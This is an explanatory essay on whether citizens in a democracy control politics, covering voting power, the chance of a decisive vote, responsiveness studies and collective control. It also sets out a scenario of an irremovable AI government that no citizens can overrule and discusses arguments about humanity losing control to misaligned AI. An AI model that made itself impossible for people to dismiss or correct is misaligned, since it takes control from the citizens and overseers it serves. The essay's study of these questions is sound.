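# Whether democracy gives ordinary citizens control over politics, and whether AI would change that

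## What it means for citizens to control politics

In a representative democracy, adult citizens elect the people who make the laws and can replace them at the next election. Political theorists have long asked how much control this gives an ordinary citizen. One difficulty is that, in a country of twenty million voters, one voter who stays home on election day almost never changes which parties win which seats. A million voters who stay home can change the government if enough of them would have voted the same way, yet each of them could truthfully say that one more ballot would have changed nothing.

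In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss humanity's "loss of control" to AI at length often fail to establish what control is. The complaint applies to politics too. To tell whether citizens would lose control if AI systems made political decisions, we need to know how much control they have now and what kind.

### Four reasons why a bus fare might fall

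Suppose a bus passenger wants the fare cut from 3 euros to 2, and it is cut to 2 in a country where the transport minister sets fares. Her part in this result varies a good deal with how it came about. The country may have held a referendum on fares in which everyone else split evenly and her vote broke the tie. She may have voted for a party that promised cheap buses and won by 800,000 votes. The minister may have always believed in cheap buses and would have cut the fare whatever anyone wanted. Or the minister may have privately preferred 3 euros but cut the fare after reading the polls, for fear of losing the next election.

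*Decisiveness* is the probability that changing one person's vote, or one group's votes, changes the result. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, political scientist Arash Abizadeh's JOP blog summary of his *Journal of Politics* article, describes a council of three parties in which a proposal passes only if Party 1 and at least one other party vote yes. The three can vote in eight patterns. Party 1 could change the result by switching its vote in six of them, and Parties 2 and 3 could each do so in two. If all eight patterns are equally likely, Party 1 has a decisiveness of 3/4 and the other parties have 1/4 each. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure, a classic index, treats decisiveness calculated this way as voting power, which makes the power of one voter among millions tiny.

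*Influence* is any effect that a person or group has on a decision, whether or not it settles the result. Abizadeh thinks the classic index misses most of it. Suppose all three parties on the council vote no. None is decisive, because the proposal would still fail if one of them switched, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped to defeat it. He compares this to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each has played a part in the killing, though the victim would have died even if only one had fired. By this reasoning, the passenger who voted with the winning side in a landslide did help to lower the fare.

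Citizens can also influence politics without voting. Kapelner (2023), in *What does it mean to have an equal say?*, sets out the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between "impact" and influence. A person's impact is what she achieves through her own opinion, regardless of what others believe. Her influence is wider and includes her power to persuade others. A newspaper columnist who campaigns for cheaper bus fares has one vote like everyone else but far more influence than most.

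*Control* is the power to make a decision go one's way, or to replace whoever takes it, without needing that decision-maker's goodwill. A passenger who wants a 2-euro bus fare doesn't have control if she gets it only because the minister has always believed in cheap buses, since she could lose it if the minister stopped believing in them. The political philosopher Brian Barry would have called her lucky. *Power and luck* (2012) quotes his definition of power as a person's ability to change outcomes "in the direction he desires" from what they would otherwise have been, and the passenger changed nothing, because the fare would have been 2 euros anyway.

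To passengers, a minister who cuts bus fares for fear of losing an election looks the same as one who cuts them out of a belief in cheap buses. In both cases, the minister signs the order alone, without a public vote on fares. But the two would have acted differently if most voters had wanted a higher fare of 4 euros. The minister who believed in cheap buses would still have cut the fare, while the one who feared the election would have raised it.

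In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) bases an account of popular control on this kind of question. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at will. The banker fears for his job, so he adopts whatever policy he thinks the autocrat wants. The autocrat therefore controls monetary policy, even if he has no opinion about interest rates, because the banker would follow any opinion the autocrat formed. Likewise, the people control an area of policy if they would get whatever policy they collectively came to want in it, even on matters they have never thought about, such as bus fares.

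### Why theorists disagree about which of these is control

The case of the minister who simply agreed with the passenger is fairly clear, but the tie is harder to judge. It gave her the power to settle the fare, but only because everybody else happened to split evenly, and she can't count on that happening again. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. One lucky tie arguably doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't let her achieve her goals reliably.

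In the landslide, the voters who wanted cheap buses had control together, but the passenger may not have had any individually. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that a citizen decides her own affairs but only takes part in deciding the country's. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, concede that no citizen controls the state individually. They argue that citizens can still be joint authors of what it does, as the players in a jazz quartet are joint authors of a performance that none of them controls alone.

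People disagree about the frightened minister for another reason. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the people in a democracy only accept or refuse those who are to rule them. He thought that the typical citizen has no definite opinion on most issues, and that parties and interest groups manufacture the opinions citizens do hold. Ingham grants both points for the sake of argument and still finds popular control possible. An adviser who can talk an autocrat into a policy has a reason to persuade him because the autocrat is the one who decides.

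Ingham acknowledges that this reply has a limit. If the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy at all, the adviser would control policy through him. Likewise, voters still control bus fares when a campaign persuades them to accept higher ones, but a bus company that could make them want any fare it chose would control fares itself. Ingham doubts that anyone has this much power over opinion where political competition is real, and points out that the power to sway people is much weaker than the power to make them want anything one chooses.

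Fear of the voters also has practical limits. It influences ministers only if enough voters would notice the fare and hold it against the government, and only if the ministers want to keep their jobs, so it has less effect on one who is about to retire.

Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, requires more than Ingham does. He holds that people control the state only to the extent that they have an "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" influence on it that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. "Unconditioned" seems close to the requirement that control not depend on anyone's goodwill. "Individualized" suggests that a majority's control over the minister would not be enough if the passenger herself had no share in it.

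### What researchers can measure from outside

Outsiders rarely know why a minister did something, so political scientists compare what governments do with what people say they want. They use two measures that are easy to confuse. *Congruence* is agreement between a policy and what a group wants, whatever the cause. *Responsiveness* is how much more likely a policy is to be adopted as public support for it rises.

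Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, gives both a precise form for votes in a legislature. A legislator's vote counts as congruent, and scores 1, if it matches what the majority in the district wants, and otherwise scores 0; a group's congruence is its members' average score. For responsiveness one fits a straight line,

Y = α + βS + e,

where Y is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, S is the share of the district in favour, α is a constant and e is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The slope β is the responsiveness.

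Policy can follow changes in public opinion and still move away from what citizens want. Matsusaka shows this with a minimum wage, but the same thing can happen with a bus fare. Suppose the fare is 3 euros, and most citizens used to want it to be 4, to pay for more buses, but now want 3. If the minister matches the change in opinion by cutting the fare by 1 euro, it falls to 2, which is less than they want. If the minister ignores the change, the fare stays at 3, as they want.

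To test whether responsiveness and congruence go together in practice, Matsusaka collected 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 American state laws that citizens later challenged in referendums, and compared each vote with the referendum result in the legislator's district. Legislators sided with the district majority 66 percent of the time (congruence), compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Each extra percentage point of district support for a law was associated with a 1.08-point rise in the chance of a yes vote (responsiveness). But when he calculated both measures separately for each law and chamber, responsiveness did not reliably predict congruence. The sample is not representative of all legislation, because laws that reach a referendum tend to be more controversial, but this does little to justify using one measure as a substitute for the other.

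An older study, Lax and Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), found a similar gap in policy itself. It estimated opinion on 39 policies across the American states and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority's view only half the time. Both can easily be true at once. If every region cuts its bus fare only once 70 percent of its people want the cut, fares will follow opinion closely, but every region where support lies between 50 and 70 percent will still have a fare that most people want cut.

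Neither congruence nor responsiveness shows that citizens control policy. Congruence could be perfect because a minister happens to share the public's tastes. Responsiveness could be high because voters take their opinions from ministers, so that opinion and policy move together but the influence runs from ministers to voters. In *Measuring Political Inequality*, Bartels (2023) distinguishes inequality of congruence from inequality of influence when he reviews research on whose views count. A rich and a poor passenger who want the same fare have equal congruence even if the minister listens to only one of them.

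### From the ballot to the bus fare

Several steps lie between casting a ballot and setting a ticket price, and citizens have a say at only some of them. Kapelner uses a jury to explain what having a say means. Jurors have a say in the verdict because their votes make up the verdict. A witness may sway it more than any single juror does, and the judge instructs the jury, but neither has a say in it. By the same test, lobbyists and advisers can greatly influence a law without having a say in it.

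On election day the passenger is like a juror, because her vote and everyone else's together decide which candidates win. The electoral rules then turn votes into seats by a formula that she cannot change that day. The elected members decide who forms a legislative majority, often through bargaining between parties after the polls close. That majority passes a statute, such as a transport act that authorises the minister to set fares. The passenger can write to her member, march or join a passengers' association, but she is now like a witness, who may influence the decision but does not make it. The last step is administration, in which the minister and the ministry's officials set the fare. An inspector can fine her for not paying it, whether she voted for this government or against it.

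Twenty-three American states let citizens challenge a law after the legislature has passed it and the governor has signed it. In California, petitioners have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which came to 546,651 as of 2024. If they succeed, voters decide whether to approve or repeal the law. Of the 33 laws in Matsusaka's study, voters repealed 15, including an Ohio law that limited collective bargaining by public employees and an Alaska law that let hunters use airplanes to hunt wolves.

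A referendum of this kind lets citizens reject a decision that somebody else made, which Pettit calls editorial power, as opposed to authorial power. Kapelner doubts that editorial power alone would be democracy in the ordinary sense, because "rule by the people" suggests that the people make the decisions. Without such a referendum, citizens control the later steps mainly through the next election, which works in the same way as the autocrat's power to dismiss the banker.

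### One citizen and the group she belongs to

Anyone making a claim about control has to specify whose control it is, and over what. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level. One person or group can control a situation while another has lost control of it, and a loss at a lower level need not mean a loss at a higher one. For example, bus passengers may have no control over this year's fare while voters at large keep control over who governs.

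*Collective control is* control that a group has when its members act together, while *individual control* is control that one person has whatever the rest of the group does. The passenger can lack individual control while belonging to a group that has collective control. A large group can still lack collective control. Lovett and Zuehl give the example of the many labourers whom the rulers of ancient Egypt conscripted to build the pyramids. Anyone who had started to organise a refusal would have faced execution, and without a way to coordinate, the labourers could not do anything else as a group.

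It is less clear whether belonging to a successful group makes an individual member powerful. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who has written at length about power and luck, said in an interview with Boag that some groups may always seem to win in voting games without each of their voters being individually powerful. On this view, a motorist in a country full of motorists gets her roads largely because so many others are like her. In a JOP blog post, Abizadeh argues instead that there is power in numbers, and that members of a permanent minority have less voting power than other citizens even when every vote has the same formal weight. If he is right, the bus passenger among the motorists has less power than they do, as well as worse luck.

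### Four uses of AI in politics

AI systems could enter the path from ballot to rule at different points, and four arrangements need separate names.

An *AI adviser* gives a politician information or recommendations, and the politician decides. For example, a minister might ask it how a 2-euro fare would affect passenger numbers and the budget, then follow or ignore its advice.

Each citizen would have her own *AI proxy*, which votes or negotiates for her based on her views. It might ask the passenger about buses, taxes and traffic, and then cast her vote on the fare. It might also bargain for her with the proxies of motorists, who could accept cheaper buses in return for a new road.

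Under a *removable AI government*, AI systems make political decisions themselves, but citizens or their representatives can overrule or dismiss them. For example, if the system sets the fare, parliament can change it or replace the system without the system's consent.

Under an *irremovable AI government*, AI systems make political decisions and no number of citizens can overrule or dismiss them. The definition doesn't depend on how the systems became irremovable or how well they govern. A system that asked all the passengers what fare they wanted, and charged the one most of them named, would still count if nobody could make it stop. The closest thing in the philosophical literature is a thought experiment by Lovett and Zuehl, in which a society replaces its legislature with an algorithm, supplied by a reliable deity, that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws.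 They write that under the algorithm "everyone is equally powerless."

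## The view that one citizen has almost no control

Lovett and Zuehl's remark about equal powerlessness described rule by algorithm, but some writers think it comes close to describing a large democracy too. These writers don't deny that elections remove governments, but they argue that the bus passenger controls almost nothing on her own, because the same party will almost certainly win whatever she does on election day.

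### Why voting rarely pays the voter

The economist Anthony Downs treated the decision to vote as a matter of cost and benefit in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A self-interested citizen gains from voting only if her vote changes the result. If p is the probability that it does, B is what the better result is worth to her, and C is what voting costs her in time and trouble, then voting pays only if

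p × B > C.

In a large electorate, p is so small that almost no realistic B is big enough to make voting worthwhile. Yet millions of people vote, which economists call the paradox of voting. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), the philosopher Zach Barnett defends voting on other grounds but agrees with Downs that it would hardly ever be rational for someone wholly self-interested.

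Downs applied the same reasoning to political knowledge. A well-informed vote is no more likely to break a tie than an ignorant one, so a citizen gains very little by studying transport policy before voting on it.

### The chance of a tie

How small is p? In the simplest case, a voter is decisive when all the others split evenly. Imagine that each of N other voters tosses a fair coin. There are 2^N equally likely patterns of votes, and the number of ties among them is C(N, N/2), the number of ways to pick half of the voters. For large N,

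P(tie) = C(N, N/2) / 2^N ≈ √(2 / (πN)).

With a million other voters, this comes to about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. This is the same Penrose-Banzhaf measure used for the council of three.

That is probably higher than most people would guess, but it depends on a perfectly even race. If each coin lands for the leading candidate with probability q, then

P(tie) ≈ √(2 / (πN)) × [4q(1 − q)]^(N/2).

At q = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so it doesn't change the chance of a tie. At q = 0.51 it equals 0.9996, and raising that to the power of 500,000 gives about 10^−87, which reduces the chance of a tie to about 10^−90.

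The philosopher Jason Brennan used this model in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) to show how little a vote is worth. As Barnett reports the example, a candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 American presidential election, and each has a 50.5 percent chance of supporting her. One more vote for her then has an expected value of $4.77 × 10^−2650.

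A better method starts from a forecast. Suppose polls and past elections suggest that the leading candidate will get 51 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that her share has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 49 and 53 percent. If the forecast follows a normal curve, its density at an even split is

f(0.5) = 1 / (0.02 × √(2π)) × e^(−(0.01/0.02)²/2) ≈ 17.6.

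With a million other voters, the possible vote shares lie one millionth apart. The chance that they split exactly evenly is therefore about

f(0.5) / N = 17.6 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 57,000.

The two methods give very different results because they treat uncertainty differently. In a million independent coin tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, so an even split is twenty standard deviations away from an expected share of 51 percent. Real forecasters are much less certain, because they don't know the true level of support and because a scandal or a recession moves many voters in the same direction at once. Barnett points out that in Brennan's example a candidate polling at 50.5 percent would be all but certain to finish between 50.4 and 50.6 percent, which is more accurate than any pollster has ever been.

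The coin model can also overstate a voter's chance of deciding the election. In an evenly split race it gives a chance of 1 in 1,250, while a forecast centred on 50 percent with the same 2-point standard deviation gives 1 in 50,000.

Past elections support the forecasting method. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (2003), Mulligan and Hunter looked at how often American elections ended with a one-vote margin. Except among the smallest elections, such margins were rarer in larger elections. Barnett notes that estimates from such data are far higher than Brennan's figure, and many are on the order of 1/N.

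### One vote in the American election of 2008

In an American presidential election, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. A voter therefore decides the presidency only if her state is tied and the national result depends on that state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both probabilities for the 2008 election and multiplied them.

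They used a forecast from 24 October 2008 to simulate the election 10,000 times, allowing for errors that could shift many states in the same direction. For each state, they counted the simulations in which its electoral votes would decide the election, given the results in the other states. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve with fat tails to the mean and spread of the state's vote margin in those simulations. They estimated the chance of a tie from the curve's height at a margin of zero.

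California had an 18 percent chance of its 55 electoral votes being needed, but even then, the chance of a tie in its large popular vote was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire had less than a 1 percent chance of being needed, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if it was. Voters had the best chance of deciding the presidency, about 1 in 10 million, in small and midsize states near the political middle of the country, such as New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The average for all American voters was 1 in 60 million, and in New York, California and Texas the chance was closer to 1 in a billion.

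The Honolulu Advertiser printed more exact figures for some states, and *Election Day Statistics* (2008), a blog post that reproduced the press story, added others:

| State | Estimated chance that one vote would decide the presidency in 2008 |
|---|---|
| New Mexico | 1 in 6.1 million |
| Virginia | 1 in 7.9 million |
| New Hampshire | 1 in 8 million |
| Colorado | 1 in 9.9 million |
| Nevada | 1 in 28.2 million |
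| Alabama | 1 in 12.2 billion |
| Oklahoma | 1 in 20.5 billion |

The estimates for contested states are fairly reliable, but those for one-sided states depend heavily on how likely the forecaster considers an unforeseen shock. The exact number for Oklahoma is therefore unreliable. When Gelman and colleagues replaced their fat-tailed curve with a normal one, which treats large shocks as less likely, the estimate for Ohio rose only from 3.1 to 3.4 chances in 100 million. The estimate for the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly Democratic, fell from 2 in a trillion to 5 × 10^−85.

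The odds also change from one election to the next. For 2016, a forecaster who goes by pakremp repeated the calculation and put New Hampshire's chance of being critical at 4 percent, and the chance of a tie there if it was critical at 1 in 40,000. Multiplied together, these give a New Hampshire voter a 1 in 1 million chance of deciding the election, about six times a New Mexico voter's chance in 2008.

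Gelman and colleagues disagree with the objection that even these numbers are too high because a one-vote margin would lead to a recount and the courts would settle the matter. If a range of close results could be disputed, one extra vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning the dispute at each of many possible margins, instead of raising it a lot at one. The total effect across those margins is about the same as in the simpler model.

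### The argument from stakes

To a self-interested voter who values the better result at $100, a 1 in 57,000 chance of deciding the election is worth about a fifth of a cent. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that many people vote for the good of others, which changes the calculation. A vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger electorate, but more people benefit if it is, so its expected benefit to everyone stays roughly the same.

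Suppose the better result is worth $100 to each of a million people, or $100 million in all. Multiplying this by the 1 in 57,000 chance of casting the deciding vote gives the vote an expected social value of about $1,760. Barnett would halve the figure to $880, because without that vote the election would have been tied, and the voter's side might have won a coin toss anyway. Either sum is much more than an hour of most people's time is worth.

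Barnett's general argument needs no detailed forecast. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each of them if the better candidate wins, d the chance of casting a decisive vote and c the cost of voting. The expected social benefit of a vote is then

½ × b × N × d.

If d is at least 1/N, this is at least b/2, so a public-spirited citizen has reason to vote whenever b is more than twice c. Barnett thinks b is often large. The American government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a president who spent it 5 percent more efficiently would be worth $500 to each citizen.

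The remaining question is whether d reaches 1/N. *Utilitarianism and Voting* illustrates the reasoning with an electorate of 1,001. The other thousand voters can produce 1,001 different scores, from 1,000–0 to 0–1,000, and if all were equally likely, the chance of a 500–500 tie would be 1 in 1,001. In a close race, scores near the middle are more likely than lopsided ones, so the chance of a tie is higher than that.

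When one candidate leads, Barnett adds two assumptions. One is that the leader is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. The other is that when a leader fails to win a majority, at least half the time she finishes within ten points of her opponent. In American Senate races from 2010 to 2018 the polling leader lost twelve times, and came within ten points in eleven of them. If the chance of an upset is u, then there is at least a u/2 chance that the leader gets between 45 and 50 percent. That range contains about N/20 possible vote counts, and a tie is at least as likely as any other. So

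d ≥ (u/2) / (N/20) = 10u/N.

A 10 percent chance of an upset is enough to bring d up to 1/N. In the million-voter example, the underdog has a 31 percent chance of winning, which guarantees that d is at least 1 in 324,000. Under the forecast, d is 1 in 57,000, well above that minimum. *Casting the Decisive Vote* explains that 1/N is a natural dividing line because it is roughly the chance at which a vote's benefit to the community begins to justify casting it.

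### What Brennan and his allies answer

Brennan wrote in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in a passage Barnett quotes, that a typical vote for a good candidate is worth "far less than a millionth of a penny." A better model gives a much higher value. If Brennan's example candidate, whose victory would be worth $33 billion, had run in 2008, a vote for her would have been worth about $550 at the average odds of 1 in 60 million of deciding the election, $3,300 in the closest states, and $33 where the odds were 1 in a billion.

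His other answers don't depend on the coin model. In a column on the Georgetown University website, he accepts the most optimistic theory available, which gives odds of 1 in 10 million for swing states, and compares voting to donating a lottery ticket to disaster relief. He writes that anyone who wants to help others should work on election day and give the earnings to an effective charity, which would do thousands of times more good than voting. The philosopher Christopher Freiman argues similarly in *A Quick Argument Against Voting* that most people should move the time they spend on politics to more effective private altruism.

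Freiman's claim that giving a day's wages to charity does "thousands of times" as much good as voting seems too strong for the average American voter. If her vote is worth $550, the donation would have to do more than a million dollars' worth of good. The claim may well be true for a voter in Oklahoma. But Barnett compares voting only with staying at home, so Freiman could be right about charity without refuting him.

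*Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), a blog post that praises Barnett's paper, argues that the paper's conclusion applies less widely in the United States. A voter who breaks a tie in her state may not change the national result, because the winner may not need that state. An upset is also much less likely in many states than in Barnett's examples.

*It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a post on Brennan's group blog, questions the other number in the multiplication, how much better one candidate is than the other. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most measurable good. According to the post, effective altruists measure what charities achieve, but often just assume the size of the difference between candidates when they defend voting.

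This is a serious problem, because a vote for the worse candidate does as much expected harm as a vote for the better one does good. If a citizen has a probability r of picking the better candidate, the value of her vote is multiplied by 2r − 1. At r = 0.6, the $1,760 falls to $352, and if she does no better than chance, it falls to zero. Brennan has argued that many voters know too little to choose well. Barnett replies that he is asking what a well-informed citizen should do, which leaves open how many citizens are well informed. A later paper, *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (2023), accepts that Barnett has shown the usual dismissal of voting to be much too hasty, but argues that his case is weaker than it seems.

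### Whether a large expected effect is control

Even if Barnett is entirely right and the vote in the million-voter example is worth $880 to the public, the voter still doesn't control the election. In 56,999 cases out of 57,000, the same candidate wins whatever she does. If the result mattered ten times as much, at $1,000 per person, the expected value of her vote would rise tenfold, but she would have no more power to get the result she wants, because control doesn't depend on what is at stake.

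Barnett and Brennan can both be right, because public-spirited people can have a reason to vote even if each of them has almost no control. Barnett argues that a vote's small chance of making a difference still matters. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which each of a nuclear reactor's many parts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Engineers who ignored chances that small would soon have a catastrophe.

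### What voters look like to a Martian

Decisiveness measures a citizen's power over who wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, asks in his 2008 essay *The American System and Misleading Labels* how much choosing the winner matters. He suggests looking at American politics as a Martian anthropologist might, ignoring official titles and watching what people do. Seen this way, Supreme Court justices make laws, because they issue short documents that tell others what they may do. Members of Congress mostly direct money to their districts and help constituents deal with the bureaucracy. Voters walk into a building and touch one of several names on a screen, from a list they did not choose.

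He puts the executive, the legislature, the courts, the bureaucracy, the parties and the media in the top rank of power. He puts voters below them, in the same rank as lobbyists, think tanks, big corporations and the rich. He thinks politicians court voters, but not noticeably more than they court the agricultural industry.

Voters do have two special powers, he writes, but they use them only when angry. They can replace the party in charge, and if they were angry enough, they could replace both parties with a new one. He calls this "the power to grunt and throw a big rock," in contrast to a lobbyist's power to draft a clause. Yet he suspects that the voters' power accounts for most of the benefit of living in a democracy, because it makes the powerful afraid to do anything too horrible.

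Yudkowsky offers this as his impression of how things work, and his essay gives no data for the ranking. He also says he hasn't checked his suggestion that living conditions in England improved as the threat of revolution grew. One commenter replied that the two parties may offer similar policies because they compete for the same voters, and that lobbyists may have influence partly because voters listen to them. If the commenter is right, some of the apparent evidence that voters are weak actually shows that they have power.

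Yudkowsky thinks that voters together hold a power that frightens governments. His essay supports the case for individual powerlessness in one respect, since even the angriest voter cannot use that power alone. But it also shows how limited that case is, because voters can use the power together.

### Organising, protesting, donating and standing for office

Some political activities have a much larger effect than casting one vote. Gelman and colleagues estimated the effect of an organiser bringing 1,000 extra supporters to the polls in New Mexico in 2008. The state had a 1.2 percent chance of being needed to win the election, and if it was needed, the extra votes had a 1.3 percent chance of flipping it. The organiser therefore had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of changing the national result, roughly a thousand times the chance from a single vote there. To have the same effect across the whole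 country, an organiser would have had to turn out 10,000 randomly chosen supporters or persuade 5,000 opponents to switch.

In the million-voter example, 1,000 extra supporters would reverse the result if the organiser's side would otherwise have got between 49.95 and 50 percent. The chance of that is about 1 in 114. This is real influence but far from control, and it depends on a thousand people being willing to listen to her.

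A protester is in a similar position, since one more marcher rarely makes a minister give way. But a protest has no fixed threshold for success, and people can repeat it next month, so a somewhat larger crowd may have more chances to make a difference. Money can buy persuasion on a large scale, but few citizens have enough to do this. Yudkowsky thinks the very rich have influence but little direct control, though one of his commenters objected that billionaires now keep candidates' campaigns going. For people who vote only to avoid being complicit in injustice, activism and charity may be substitutes. *Must Good Samaritans Vote* (2021) describes Brennan's challenge to anyone who defends a duty to vote on such grounds, which is to explain why citizens couldn't meet that duty through activism or charity instead.

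A citizen can gain the most control by standing for office. In a parliament of 101 members, the coin formula gives each member an 8 percent chance of breaking a tie among the other 100. Party discipline makes that figure unrealistic, but any plausible figure is thousands of times higher than a voter's chance. But only 101 people can hold those seats, and others decide who may compete for them. Yudkowsky recounts that when the comedian Stephen Colbert tried to enter the South Carolina Democratic presidential primary, the state party's executive council voted 13–3 to keep him off the ballot because he was not a serious candidate. Several commenters defended the council, arguing that a nomination belongs to the party and that Colbert could have run as an independent.

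### From powerlessness to indifference about AI

One argument for indifference to AI systems taking over political decisions is that an ordinary citizen has almost no individual control over those decisions now, so she would have almost none to lose. On this argument, she would have little reason to object if the AI systems decided well.

Nobody appears to have published this full argument about the single voter, though its parts exist separately. Downs and Brennan make the claim about the voter. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, comes closest to making the one about AI in a forum post, *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*. He questions the common worry that AI could make humanity "lose control of its future", because in a fairly strong sense humanity never had that control. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that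 slavery and large states would follow. As long as societies compete or drift at random, he writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future."

Garfinkel is writing about humanity and whole generations, and he doesn't conclude that people should be indifferent. He thinks the outcome of AI could be much worse by our values than the rise of farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers. He insists that whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. One of the clearer worries he proposes is that even the most powerful people might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives. He compares this to the film *The Matrix*, whose characters may have almost as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but much less over their own lives.

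The same separation weakens the argument for indifference. A citizen with no control over the bus fare still has to pay it, so she has reason to care who sets it and how. She has another reason, based on Barnett's sums. Under an AI government that voters could not remove, her chance of casting the decisive vote would fall from 1 in 57,000 to zero. She would lose very little control, but by the earlier figures her community would lose an expected $880 worth of good each time she would have voted well.

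A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that AI threatens humanity's potential to control its future, and that humanity could lose this potential without ever having used it. Yudkowsky's voters may be in a similar position, since for generations they have not used their power to throw out the whole party system. Others think there is more to lose. Wilbin, introducing an interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, writes that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and that liberal democracy changed this only recently. A defender of the argument for indifference could accept that history and reply that the people won this control as a body, and that no single citizen ever held more than a tiny share of it.

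## The view that citizens control politics together

Many democratic theorists accept that one vote almost never decides an election but still hold that citizens control politics. They think citizens have this control jointly, and that each citizen has a real share in it. It is hard to explain what one citizen's share consists of, since it can't be her tiny chance of breaking a tie.

### What a bloc of voters can do

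In the million-voter example, the leading candidate, A, expects 51 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose that 10,000 of her supporters are angry about bus fares and switch to her opponent, B. This lowers A's share by one point, so it changes the winner if she would otherwise have got between 50 and 51 percent. If the forecast follows a normal curve, the chance of that is

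Φ(0) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a result falls below a point z standard deviations from the mean. The deserters therefore have a 19 percent chance of changing the result. If they only stayed at home, A's lead would shrink by half as much and the figure would be 9 percent. If 50,000 people switched, B's chance of winning would rise from 31 to 98 percent. A bloc of 500,001 needs no forecast at all, because whichever candidate its members all vote for wins.

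A majority that votes together has, as a group, control in the full sense, because it can decide an election whatever everyone else wants.

It proves much less about the members. If the 10,000 change sides one at a time, at most one of them can be the person whose switch costs A the election, so the group's 19 percent is the sum of each member's chance of being that person. Each member's chance is about 1 in 52,000, close to the 1 in 57,000 for a single vote, so joining the bloc barely changes the passenger's own chance of deciding the election.

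We also can't tell from the arithmetic which groups are able to act. About 143,000 of the million voters were born on a Tuesday. If they all voted for B, B would almost certainly win, but nobody thinks people born on Tuesdays control the government.

### Causing a result without deciding it

The passenger would have a larger share if her vote counted as a cause of the result even though it wasn't decisive, like a shot from one of Abizadeh's two assassins. Alvin Goldman (1999), in *Why Citizens Should Vote*, treats votes this way, using the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. On this account, something is a partial cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result, even if other sets would have been enough too.

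The economist Geoffrey Brennan (not Jason Brennan) and Sayre-McCord show how this works for votes in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014). Suppose the winner gets 6,000 votes and the loser gets 3,999. Any 4,000 of the winner's votes would have been enough, but removing one vote from a set of 4,000 would leave too few to win. Each of the 6,000 votes belongs to some such set, so Goldman counts every one as a partial cause of her victory.

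The historian Richard Tuck has a stricter version. He thinks that some particular set of votes actually settled the election, namely the votes that first took the winner past the number she needed as officials counted them. If M people vote and N of them support the winner, the chance that a given supporter's vote was in that set is

g = (M − N + 1) / N.

In the example this is 4,000/6,000, or two thirds. If A gets 510,000 votes out of a million, g is 96 percent, and it would be the same in an electorate a hundred times larger with the same vote shares. Goldman disagrees that late votes count for less. He points out that US senators keep answering a roll call after the outcome is clear, and that by convention all their votes register together at the end.

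Others have built on this approach. In *A note on measuring voters' responsibility*, Felsenthal and Machover (2009) proposed a measure of how much a voter contributed to a particular result. In *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, Mladenović and Vasić (2024) use Goldman's idea of partial causes to answer Downs's puzzle about why anyone votes.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord accept that a group of voters, not just one pivotal member, is responsible for a result. Someone who voted for Hitler in July 1932 can't excuse himself by saying that his vote changed nothing. But they doubt that being a cause of a result should guide what people do. They imagine a coastguard station with seven people on call when two boats get into trouble, one with 140 people aboard and the other with one. The station's large rescue boat needs a crew of six and its small one a crew of one. A seventh person on the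 large rescue boat could claim a part in saving 140 lives, but she would do far more good by taking the small one and saving the person nobody else would reach.

Another point in their paper matters even more for control. Nobody can cause a victory that doesn't happen, so a citizen who only wanted to be a cause should vote for whoever is going to win. If she did this at every election, she would be a partial cause of every government she lived under, but she would control nothing, because she would be adjusting her votes to the results. Goldman has shown that an unneeded vote can have influence, but control also requires that the influence push things where the voter wants them to go.

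### Influence that doesn't depend on goodwill

Pettit's theory starts from the distinction between influence and control. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, reports Pettit's example of a man who stands in the middle of a junction waving his hands. The man influences the traffic by causing chaos, but a police officer who waves her hands in the same place controls the traffic, because she gives it a direction. For Pettit, the people control the state only if they share equally in influencing it and in deciding the direction their influence gives it.

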